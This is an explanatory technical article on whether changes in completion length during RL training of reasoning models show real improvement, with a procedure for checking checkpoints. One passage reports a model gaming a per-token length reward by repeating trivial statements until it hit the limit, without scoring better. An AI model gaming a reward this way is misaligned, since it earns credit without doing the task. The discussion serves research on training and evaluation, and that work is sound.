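The study closest to a test of whether early length predicts later capability looks instead at entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) first trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model to imitate worked solutions. They saved checkpoints after between 1 and 5.8 passes through the data and trained each one three times with GRPO, for a total of 15 runs.

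More imitation raised the model's pass@1 before GRPO from 15.1% to 18.7%. But its best pass@10 during GRPO, the chance that at least one of ten answers is right, fell from 80.6% to 48.1%, so the checkpoint with the highest pass@1 was the worst starting point. Entropy before GRPO correlated positively with the result (a rank correlation of 0.69), and pass@1 correlated negatively (−0.75).

Aphale and Liu attribute this to GRPO's need for both right and wrong answers to the same question. A low-entropy model writes nearly the same answer every time, so it rarely produces both. In the most heavily imitation-trained model, pass@1 fell to 2% during GRPO. At that rate, all eight sampled answers to a question are wrong about 85% of the time ($0.98^8$), and the question then has no effect on the update.

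Early accuracy can therefore be a poor guide too, so a second indicator could help. But entropy worked less well when Aphale and Liu repeated the experiment with a 6.7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, where the checkpoint with the highest entropy finished with the lowest pass@10, although all four results were close. The 15 runs differed mainly in the amount of imitation training, so anything that changed with it could have looked like a good predictor.

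Aphale and Liu cite a broader study in which Kang and colleagues used pass@64 and a measure of how well the model generalizes to predict results after reinforcement learning. Together, the two measures explained 94% of the variation in those results. Developers can make measurements like these before reinforcement learning begins, so a length indicator would have to improve on the predictions they already allow.

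### Growth with and without better reasoning

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, March 2025) provides the most favourable evidence for length. Zeng and colleagues used GRPO to train ten base models on questions from GSM8K and MATH, rewarding only correct answers. Over 80 training iterations, DeepSeek-Math-7B's completions grew from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200. Zeng and colleagues report that the model's performance more than tripled, but their results table shows a smaller increase, from an average of 11.3% to 29.2% across six benchmarks, or a factor of about 2.6.

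The extra text seems to have contained actual reasoning. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o label the reasoning in the answers and found that checking a result and working through cases became roughly three to four times as common in this model. But length and accuracy rose over the same period, so this run doesn't show that length was an earlier sign of improvement than accuracy.

Comparing all ten models weakens the case for length further. These four show the range:

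| Model | Change in completion length | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | From about 300 to over 1,200 tokens | 11.3% | 29.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Notable growth | 27.6% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Growth inflated by repetition | 5.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | No notable growth | 37.2% | 59.5% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 22.3 percentage points, the most of the ten models, even though it was the only one whose completions did not grow notably. Ranking the runs by growth in length would have put it last.

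The truncation rate revealed a problem with Mistral-7B that its length curve did not show. For most models, fewer than 5% of completions hit the generation cap, and the average length of finished completions rose steadily. Mistral-7B's completions hit the cap far more often, and the average length of those that finished fluctuated. Zeng and colleagues read its output and found incoherent text in a mixture of languages.

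Runaway repetition raises the average completion length even if the finished completions get no longer. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K still rose from 21.2% to 75.0%, so the repetition is a reason to distrust its length curve but doesn't prove that training failed.

### Steady shortening under a low cap

A falling curve can mislead in the same way. In *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, with plain GRPO and a cap of about 4,000 tokens, down from up to 24,000 in its earlier training. The reward depended only on correctness, but completions shortened sharply at first and then kept getting shorter.

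Early in training, the model was about as accurate as models trained with methods designed to shorten answers. Its accuracy later fluctuated and then gradually declined. Length fell both while accuracy held up and while it declined, so the length curve did not show when the decline began.

The checker caused part of the problem by marking unfinished answers wrong. The researchers took answers of up to about 8,000 tokens from the original model, cut them at 4,000 and checked them again. About 29% of the answers that had been right now failed, and most of these had lost only the final answer or the last few steps. GRPO penalizes the entire failed answer, including the sound reasoning before the cut.

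The checkpoint the researchers selected still averaged slightly higher than the original model on five mathematics benchmarks (53.6% against 52.4%), with completions about a quarter shorter. But they had selected it using AIME 2024, one of the five, and without that benchmark the gain shrinks from 1.2 percentage points to 0.3. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 32.5% as the average completion shrank from 4,860 tokens to 1,515.

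Their remedy changes which steps receive credit. In a wrong or unfinished answer, it sets the advantage to zero for the model's most confident steps, so the update doesn't penalize them. In a right answer, it does the same for the least confident steps, so the update doesn't reinforce them. Under the same cap, this raised average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks to 54.5% and shortened completions to 3,407 tokens, compared with 3,775 for plain GRPO. The model also reached 37.2% on GPQA-Diamond. A low cap therefore doesn't have to damage a model, but the length curve falls in much the same way whether or not the model is damaged.

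### What happens when length earns a reward

Longer completions can accompany good reasoning when training doesn't reward length, because a model has to write more to check its work or try a second approach. If training rewards length, the model can earn the same reward by repeating itself, which is easier to learn.

This happened in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, the study in which a reward for length produced longer answers but no better scores. The bonus was 0.001 per token, so 700 extra tokens added 0.7 to the reward, compared with 1 for a right answer. When asked where a giraffe was in relation to a person, the model listed statements such as that the giraffe was not above the person and that it was not below the person, until it reached the length limit.

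*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tried several ways of encouraging longer answers. All of them increased length, and all appeared to hurt performance except one, which rewarded reasoning actions instead of length. As answers grew longer, the model finished fewer of them.

Entropy, another indicator, can fail in the same way. Aphale and Liu tried to improve their worst checkpoint by raising its entropy with a technique that spreads some probability evenly over all possible tokens. Its best pass@10 during GRPO fell from 52.7% to 21.4%. High entropy had helped when it came from a variety of plausible answers, but the added entropy was mostly noise.

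### Sudden collapse under length penalties

Penalizing length can do even more damage. Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a penalty on right answers that were long for their question. Accuracy began to decline after about 40 steps, while completions continued to shrink. Each cell gives accuracy and average tokens, and the last column is average accuracy over five benchmarks:

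| Training | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4%, 2,370 | 74.1%, 15,326 | 81.9% |
| Length penalty, before the collapse | 95.4%, 1,323 | 71.9%, 9,266 | 81.9% |
| Length penalty, after the collapse | 94.6%, 250 | 32.1%, 2,037 | 68.5% |
| GRPO-λ | 95.5%, 1,114 | 74.4%, 8,714 | 83.4% |

Before the collapse, the penalty seemed to be working, since completions were much shorter and average accuracy was unchanged. Afterwards, accuracy had fallen by more than half on AIME 2024 but barely at all on GSM8K.

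*Step-GRPO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse with another length penalty. Validation accuracy dropped from about 0.82 to 0.74 while completions shortened rapidly.

Some penalties also discourage the model from searching for an answer it has not yet found. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Shorten After You’re Right*, tested a length reward that the Chinese company Moonshot had used for its Kimi k1.5 model. It gives each answer a score based on its length $\ell_i$ and the shortest and longest answers to the same question:

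$$\lambda_i=0.5-\frac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}$$

A right answer receives $\lambda_i$, while a wrong one receives $\lambda_i$ if $\lambda_i$ is negative and zero otherwise. Suppose a model gives three wrong answers of 200, 600 and 1,000 tokens. Their length rewards are 0, 0 and −0.5, so this reward discourages only the longest one. When Yuan and colleagues applied it from the start of training on the knights-and-knaves puzzles, completions quickly became very short and accuracy became unstable or fell.

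Dai and colleagues gave every wrong answer the same reward, zero, and still saw a collapse. Sparing long wrong answers an extra penalty is therefore not enough by itself to prevent one.

### Delayed and adaptive penalties

Yuan and colleagues avoid a collapse by penalizing only correct answers that are longer than the shortest correct answer to the same question by a set margin. They also switch the penalty off whenever accuracy on the current batch of questions falls too far below the best so far. On the logic puzzles, they set the length margin at 200 tokens and the accuracy margin at 5 percentage points.

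With this method, the model solved 93% of the puzzles, compared with 79% after ordinary training, and its final completions averaged 535 tokens instead of 2,632. The gain in accuracy may be partly due to a weak baseline, since the original Logic-RL model reached 89%, though it started from a different model. In three mathematics setups, completions were 20% to 45% shorter at the end of training, and average accuracy changed by −0.1 to +1.7 percentage points.

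When the reward is introduced seems to matter a great deal. Yuan and colleagues applied the Kimi reward after ordinary training had finished, and accuracy on the puzzles was 82%, with completions averaging 763 tokens. The same reward caused a collapse when they used it from the beginning.

Dai and colleagues' GRPO-λ ranks the questions in each batch by how often the model answers them correctly and penalizes length only on the top 20%. The other questions keep the ordinary reward for a right answer. Accuracy stayed stable for at least 100 steps, and completions were about half as long as the original model's.

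Chen and colleagues count reasoning steps instead of tokens. Their method, Step-GRPO, treats words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" as the boundaries between steps, and multiplies the reward for a right answer by

$$1-0.5\tanh\left(\frac{k_i-\mu}{\mu}\right)$$

where $k_i$ is the number of steps in the answer and $\mu$ is the average number in the right answers to that question. If the average is 10, a right answer with 5 steps has its reward multiplied by about 1.23, and one with 20 steps by about 0.62. During training, the method also cuts an attempt short once the model is confident of its answer. Completions fell from about 9,000 tokens to 4,000 while validation accuracy stayed near 0.82.

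Chen and colleagues also tested GRPO-λ and found a smaller advantage than the original study had. On Qwen3-8B, GRPO-λ matched the untrained model's average accuracy of 79.9% with 37% fewer tokens, while Step-GRPO reached 82.1% with 32% fewer. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, Step-GRPO scored 63.2%, above the untrained model's 61.2% but below plain GRPO's 66.1%. Step-GRPO also relies on a proxy, and a model could learn to avoid the word "Wait" without removing any steps.

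Two of these remedies use accuracy to decide when shortening is safe. Yuan and colleagues monitor accuracy for each batch, and Dai and colleagues monitor it for each question. Neither uses the length curve to judge whether the model is still reasoning well.

### Mistakes that follow from trusting the curve

A developer who expects length to rise may stop a good run when it falls early. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that first trained under a cap of about 8,000 tokens. Its completions shrank and its accuracy dropped, taking 1,000 to 2,000 steps to recover. After the cap rose to 16,000, average length grew from 4,000 tokens to about 6,500 within 500 steps, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62%. A developer who stopped the run during the early decline, whether because of length or accuracy, would have missed this improvement.

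The curve can also change direction more than once. In *GeometryZero* (2025), the completions of 7-billion-parameter models grew quickly for a few steps, then shrank, then grew again, so a forecast would have depended on when the slope was measured. *SortedRL* (2026) found that improvements in mathematics tended to appear while length was falling, although its training method groups answers by length, which makes the curve rise and fall.

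A rule that stops training whenever length falls would also have ended the successful code-reasoning run of Tang, Ye and colleagues, in which the model finished more of its answers. *Shorter but not Worse* (2025) describes a similar run, in which the length cap cut off more than 15% of the early completions. The average length then fell, while the shortest completions got longer.

The opposite expectation, that shorter is better, can lead a developer to keep a bad checkpoint. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that generates queries for a recommendation system. Under a simple length penalty, the median reasoning trace fell to 6 tokens while the quality score was still 72.8%, well above the 65.5% at the start. With further training, the share of answers with any written reasoning fell to 0.2%. The last checkpoint took the least compute to run, but its quality score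 was 64.8%, slightly below the score before training.

Longer completions can lead people to announce emergent reasoning too soon. Most of the Qwen2.5 models in *SimpleRL-Zoo* wrote longer answers without showing more self-reflection. The Llama run in the Dr. GRPO study resembled DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but part of its growth in length came from the loss function. Reflection can also start before anyone notices it. Xie and colleagues found self-checking and exploration in their model by step 10, and the related words gradually became more common after that.

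A model may write out what looks like a method without using it to reach its answer. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained a model to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. With a reward for the answer alone, completions quickly shortened. With an added reward for format, they stayed about as long as before training, and nearly all contained Python code. But the model did not work through the code to get its answer, and accuracy ended up similar under both reward schemes.

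People may also underrate a capable model because it writes little. In the visual reasoning study, training raised the base model's score on a benchmark of questions about images from 31.4% to 59.5%, and its answers grew longer and began to include self-correction. An instruction-tuned version trained by the same method gave short, generic reasoning but improved from 55.6% to 66.0%. The base model's larger gain may make its training more interesting to a researcher, but a user who only needs right answers to such questions would be better off with the instruction-tuned model.

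## How can one check what a change in length means?

The best check is to compare the accuracy of the earlier and later checkpoints on the same questions, especially hard and unfamiliar ones. Most people first notice a change in length in the training log, but they can't tell from the log what the change means, because its averages combine right and wrong answers to easy and hard questions.

### What training libraries log

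TRL is Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models. Its documentation page for GRPO, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, lists these statistics among others:

| Statistic | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| `mean_length` | Average length of all completions | Whether right or wrong, easy or hard, finished or unfinished answers changed |
| `min_length`, `max_length` | Shortest and longest completion | Everything in between |
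| `mean_terminated_length` | Average length of finished completions | Completions that hit the generation cap, often on hard questions |
| `clipped_ratio` | Truncation rate | Which questions the unfinished completions belong to |
| `frac_reward_zero_std` | Share of samples whose whole group got the same reward | Whether those groups were all right or all wrong |

The logging code in Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* can mislead in two ways. If no completion in a batch finishes, it records the length of finished completions as zero, so that curve can drop just when completions have become too long. It also averages every statistic over the logging interval, ten steps by default, so the plotted maximum is an average of several maxima.

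TRL caps generations at 256 tokens by default, which is far too few for competition mathematics. Its default loss also weights all tokens equally instead of dividing by each answer's length, so a length curve from TRL may not be comparable with one from the original GRPO formula.

The Chinese-language documentation for verl, another training library, has a similar list of length metrics (*训练配置参数与指标说明*). The main average counts aborted samples as zero tokens, so if 10% of samples abort and the rest average 3,000 tokens, the logged average is 2,700. A second average excludes aborted samples but still includes completions that hit the length cap. By default, verl samples tokens from the model's probability distribution during training but always takes the most probable token during validation, so lengths from the two are not comparable.

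swift, a third library, also logs the average, shortest and longest lengths and the truncation rate. If a log has no average for finished answers, it can be calculated from the overall average $\bar\ell$, the generation cap $C$ and the truncation rate $c$:

$$\bar\ell_{\text{finished}}=\frac{\bar\ell-c\,C}{1-c}$$

If completions average 5,000 tokens, the cap is 8,000 tokens and 25% of completions are truncated, then the finished completions average 4,000 tokens. This calculation assumes that every unfinished completion is exactly as long as the cap, so samples aborted before reaching it have to be removed first.

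Average completion length can also change much less than the length of the model's shortest correct answers. In *ExpThink* (2026), average length fell from about 8,000 tokens to 6,300 over 55 training steps, while the length of the shortest correct answer found so far for each question, averaged over the questions, fell from about 5,500 tokens to 1,000. The second figure is a running minimum, so it can only fall, but it shows that the model sometimes solved problems in far fewer tokens than average.

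The statistics listed by TRL and verl don't separate the lengths of correct and incorrect answers. In TRL, a developer can add this split through the reward function, which receives each completion's tokens and can log custom metrics. TRL averages these metrics across processors, so if each processor logged the average length of its correct answers, a processor with one correct answer would count as much as one with twenty. Logging the total tokens in correct answers and the number of correct answers is therefore safer.

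### A procedure in seven steps

The table gives the steps in order. They apply whether completions have become longer or shorter.

| Step | Result that supports better reasoning | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rerun both checkpoints on a fixed test | Accuracy rises, or holds with shorter answers | The change in length disappears, or accuracy falls |
| 2. Separate finished and unfinished answers | Finished answers are more often right | Only the truncation rate has changed |
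| 3. Split by difficulty and correctness | Accuracy holds or rises in every group | Accuracy falls on hard questions, or only wrong answers change length |
| 4. Compare at equal token budgets | The later checkpoint is more accurate at every budget | It is more accurate only at some budgets, or at none |
| 5. Test harder and unfamiliar problems | Accuracy holds or rises there too | The gain is limited to familiar problems |
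| 6. Sample many answers per question | The model can solve at least as many questions as before | Some questions have become unsolvable |
| 7. Read the traces | Lost text was repetition, or added text catches mistakes | Lost checks used to catch mistakes, or added text is repetition |

### Fixing the test and counting unfinished answers

Training batches contain different questions at each step, so the average completion length can change even if the model doesn't. Testing an earlier and a later checkpoint on the same held-out questions, with the same prompt, sampling temperature and generation cap, removes this effect. If the average length is the same for both checkpoints, the change logged during training probably came from the training questions or settings.

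Two checkpoints of one run also split text into tokens the same way. Different models split it differently, but this usually has only a small effect on token counts. *LiveK12Bench* (2026), a test based on high-school examinations, found that token counts for identical prompts differed by less than 9% between models, while completion lengths differed about fivefold.

The token cap should leave both checkpoints enough room to finish their answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on logic problems with a cap of about 32,000 tokens for prompt and completion together. Gemini 2.5 Pro was usually right when it finished, but it often ran out of room, so its overall accuracy of 75% understates how well it reasons on these problems. Similarly, a checkpoint's accuracy can rise because it finishes more answers, even if its reasoning hasn't improved.

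The average length of finished answers can also be misleading, because it can rise when a model starts finishing its longest answers, even if no individual answer has become longer.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer tests two checkpoints and gets the following results. All the numbers are invented.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 95%, 1,500 tokens | 95%, 600 tokens |
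| Hard questions | 40%, 12,000 tokens | 30%, 5,000 tokens |
| Test with nine-tenths easy questions | 89.5%, 2,550 tokens | 88.5%, 1,040 tokens |
| Test with an even split | 67.5%, 6,750 tokens | 62.5%, 2,800 tokens |

On the mostly easy test, the model seems to have used 59% fewer tokens and lost one percentage point of accuracy. On the test split evenly between easy and hard questions, the saving is almost the same, but accuracy falls by five points. The same model took both tests, which differ only in their mix of questions. It probably dropped text it didn't need on easy questions, but it now fails more often on hard ones.

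Splitting the answers to the hard questions by correctness could show more. Suppose the earlier checkpoint's right answers averaged 6,000 tokens and its wrong ones 16,000, for an overall average of 12,000. If the later checkpoint's right answers still average 6,000, its wrong ones must average about 4,600 to give 5,000 overall. The model would then be giving up sooner rather than solving problems more directly. As in the earlier averaging example, the overall average can't show this.

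The developer should sort questions into easy and hard before comparing the checkpoints. If the sorting uses the same answers as the comparison, some questions will count as hard only because the earlier checkpoint happened to fail them, and the later one will seem to improve on them. Sorting by a published difficulty level or a separate set of samples avoids this. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts questions by how well the base model answers them before reinforcement learning, from those it solves easily to those it cannot solve.

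### Putting a range on the difference

A ten-point drop on hard questions could be partly chance. To estimate how much, the developer can use a bootstrap, which repeats the comparison on many random versions of the test:

1. For each question, subtract the earlier checkpoint's accuracy from the later checkpoint's.
2. Draw as many questions as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
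3. Average the differences for the drawn questions.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

The same draws give a range for the change in length. If the test has easy and hard questions, drawing from each group separately keeps the mix the same.

Resampling must keep all the answers to a question together. Sixteen answers to one question mostly measure how the model does on that question, so they are weaker evidence than single answers to sixteen different questions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole questions for the same reason.

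Comparing the checkpoints question by question also removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. For $n$ questions with differences $d_i$ and an average difference $\bar d$, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error as

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

The 95% range is roughly $\bar d\pm1.96\,SE$. Suppose the invented test has 200 questions with 16 answers each from both checkpoints, and the differences on hard questions have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The ranges for the ten-point drop are then about:

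| Test | Hard questions | Range by question | Range if all answers count as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-tenths easy | 20 | −21 to +1 points | −17 to −3 points |
| Even split | 100 | −15 to −5 points | −13 to −7 points |

On the mostly easy test, the correctly calculated range for the change includes zero, so the drop might be due to chance. Treating the answers as independent would wrongly rule out chance. More answers per question would help only a little, and the developer needs more hard questions.

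This kind of error seems to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the question-by-question differences and their standard errors alongside the scores.

When one tests many checkpoints or groups of questions, some differences will look real by chance. *evalci* corrects for the number of comparisons. Resampling questions cannot show whether a second training run would have the same result, so a claim about the training method needs repeated runs.

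### Equal token budgets

The later checkpoint in the example uses less than half as many tokens on hard questions as the earlier one, so comparing only their accuracy ignores the saving. One solution is to give both the same limit per answer, such as 5,000 tokens, and have them answer immediately when they reach it. Without that last instruction, the earlier checkpoint would get no credit for answers it had worked out but not yet stated.

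Stopping early can even help, since all six models in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) kept reasoning well past the point where their accuracy peaked. If the earlier checkpoint scores 35% on the hard questions when stopped at 5,000 tokens, stopping it there would have been better than the extra training. If it scores 20%, the later checkpoint makes better use of a small token budget, though it is still less accurate than the earlier one when more tokens are available.

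It is best to repeat the check at several token limits and plot accuracy against tokens. Brown, cited in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), recommends such curves over a single score because models keep improving as they use more computation.

The developer can also fix the total number of tokens per question and let the later checkpoint make more attempts. With 60,000 tokens, the earlier checkpoint can give five answers to a hard question and the later one twelve. If every hard question had the same chance of success, the earlier checkpoint would get at least one answer right 92% of the time ($1-0.6^5$) and the later one 99% ($1-0.7^{12}$). But if the later checkpoint always solves 30% of the hard questions and never solves the rest, twelve attempts are no better than one. The later checkpoint's average accuracy is 30% in both cases, so the developer has to check its accuracy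 on each question.

### Harder problems and many samples

Testing a model on harder and unfamiliar problems can show whether it has lost reasoning it needs only occasionally. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a small Llama model trained with a length penalty shortened its answers on GSM8K from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. On GSM-Hard, a set unlike its training data, accuracy fell from 15.3% to 8.1%. The drop on GSM-Hard was smaller in percentage points but larger relative to the starting accuracy (47%, compared with 34% on GSM8K), so the proportional loss is also worth reporting when accuracy starts low.

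In *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026), longer answers were more often wrong early in training with length penalties, so shortening them seemed to do little harm. This correlation weakened as training continued, and stronger penalties reduced accuracy more for the same reduction in length, including on new competition problems. The paper concludes that the penalties gradually moved from removing redundancy to removing necessary reasoning. If shorter answers to the same question stop being more accurate, this may therefore be a sign that further shortening will do harm.

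Sampling many answers can reveal a loss that pass@1 misses. If $c$ of $n$ answers to a question are right, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 of 64 answers to a question are right, pass@16 for that question is 44%. A model that no longer produces such rare right answers can still have a higher pass@1 if it has become more reliable on other questions.

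*What Broke & Why* reports that after reinforcement learning, pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The guide concludes that such training makes a model more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve. But the test had only 30 problems, so the drop in pass@64 amounts to a single problem.

Gains and losses can also offset each other in a total. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked which problems a model could solve in 256 attempts. Some problems became solvable during training, but more stopped being solvable. In the invented example, the developer might find that 80 of 100 hard questions were solvable before training and 65 are now. If the model gained 5 and lost 20, the 20 lost questions are the best place to look for missing reasoning.

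A model can lose variety even on problems it still solves. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) found that reinforcement learning halved the range of solutions a model reached on problems it solved at every checkpoint. Most of the change came before the first arithmetic operation, so comparing how answers begin is a quick way to detect it. Neither this result nor the pass@64 result shows that shorter answers cause the narrowing, so variety has to be measured separately from length.

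### Reading the traces

The most useful traces to read come from questions that the earlier checkpoint usually solves and the later one usually fails. The reader should not know which checkpoint wrote which answer. For each check in the longer trace, the reader can note whether it found a mistake, confirmed a result for the first time or repeated an earlier check. Losing repeated checks does no harm, but losing checks that found mistakes could explain a drop in accuracy. The sample should also include some right answers from both checkpoints, because a model can skip an important check and still be right.

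Automatic measures can help with large numbers of traces. The failed-step fraction shows whether the model now abandons fewer attempts, and a same-plan comparison can show whether it writes out the same approach more briefly. *ReEfBench* (2026) scores repetition and whether planning and reflection advance the argument, which is more informative than counting words such as "wait".

Kaiser and colleagues use an even simpler measure, which is how much a standard compression program shrinks the text. A trace that shrinks to 20% of its size contains more repetition than one that shrinks to 50%. But short texts usually compress less well, so a shorter trace can look less repetitive just because it is short. Comparing pieces of equal size avoids this. Compression also doesn't show whether a step is correct or necessary.

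### Scores that combine accuracy and length

Some recent benchmarks combine accuracy and token use in one number. Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, whose 2026 version covers 37 models and effort settings, calculate

$$\text{OckScore}=\text{accuracy}-10\ln\left(\frac{T}{10{,}000}+1\right)$$

where accuracy is a percentage and $T$ is the average number of output tokens. For a model that writes very little, 1,000 extra tokens cost about one point. At an average of 10,000 tokens they cost about half a point, and at 40,000 about a fifth. The formula therefore rewards brevity most among models that are already brief. It can still outweigh accuracy: Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 73.2 with 76.0% accuracy and about 3,300 tokens, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 60.1 with 82.5% and about 83,600 tokens.

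Small differences in this score mean little. GPT-5.5 scores 82.2 with 86.0% accuracy at medium effort, and 81.6 with 90.0% accuracy at its highest setting. The benchmark has 200 questions, so the four-point gap in accuracy is eight questions, and chance could easily reverse the order. Du and colleagues also selected questions on which models differ greatly in length, so the benchmark probably exaggerates the gaps a user would see on ordinary questions.

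Kaiser and colleagues instead calculate the number of right answers per 1,000 tokens:

$$E_0=\frac{1{,}000\times\text{share of right answers}}{\text{average tokens}}$$

This ratio rewards saving tokens much more strongly. Halving the length makes up for losing half the right answers, so a model that guesses in a few words can score higher than one that reasons carefully. Kaiser and colleagues use the ratio mainly to diagnose why one model scores lower than another, by splitting it into the share of answers that finish, the accuracy of those that do, and the average length.

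The two formulas give different verdicts on the invented checkpoints:

| Test and checkpoint | OckScore | Right answers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-tenths easy, earlier | 87.2 | 0.35 |
| Nine-tenths easy, later | 87.5 | 0.85 |
| Even split, earlier | 62.3 | 0.10 |
| Even split, later | 60.0 | 0.22 |

OckScore slightly favours the later checkpoint on the mostly easy test and the earlier one on the even split. The ratio favours the later checkpoint on both, even though that checkpoint solves fewer hard questions.

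Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, judge whether extra tokens are worthwhile by dividing the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, by the factor by which the number of tokens grows. A result above 1 means they are, though users who value accuracy differently can choose another threshold. In the invented example, the earlier checkpoint's extra text scores 0.41 on the mostly easy test (1 point for 2.45 times the tokens) and 2.07 on the even split (5 points for 2.41 times the tokens). A developer whose users mostly ask easy questions might therefore prefer the later checkpoint, even though it is worse at hard problems.
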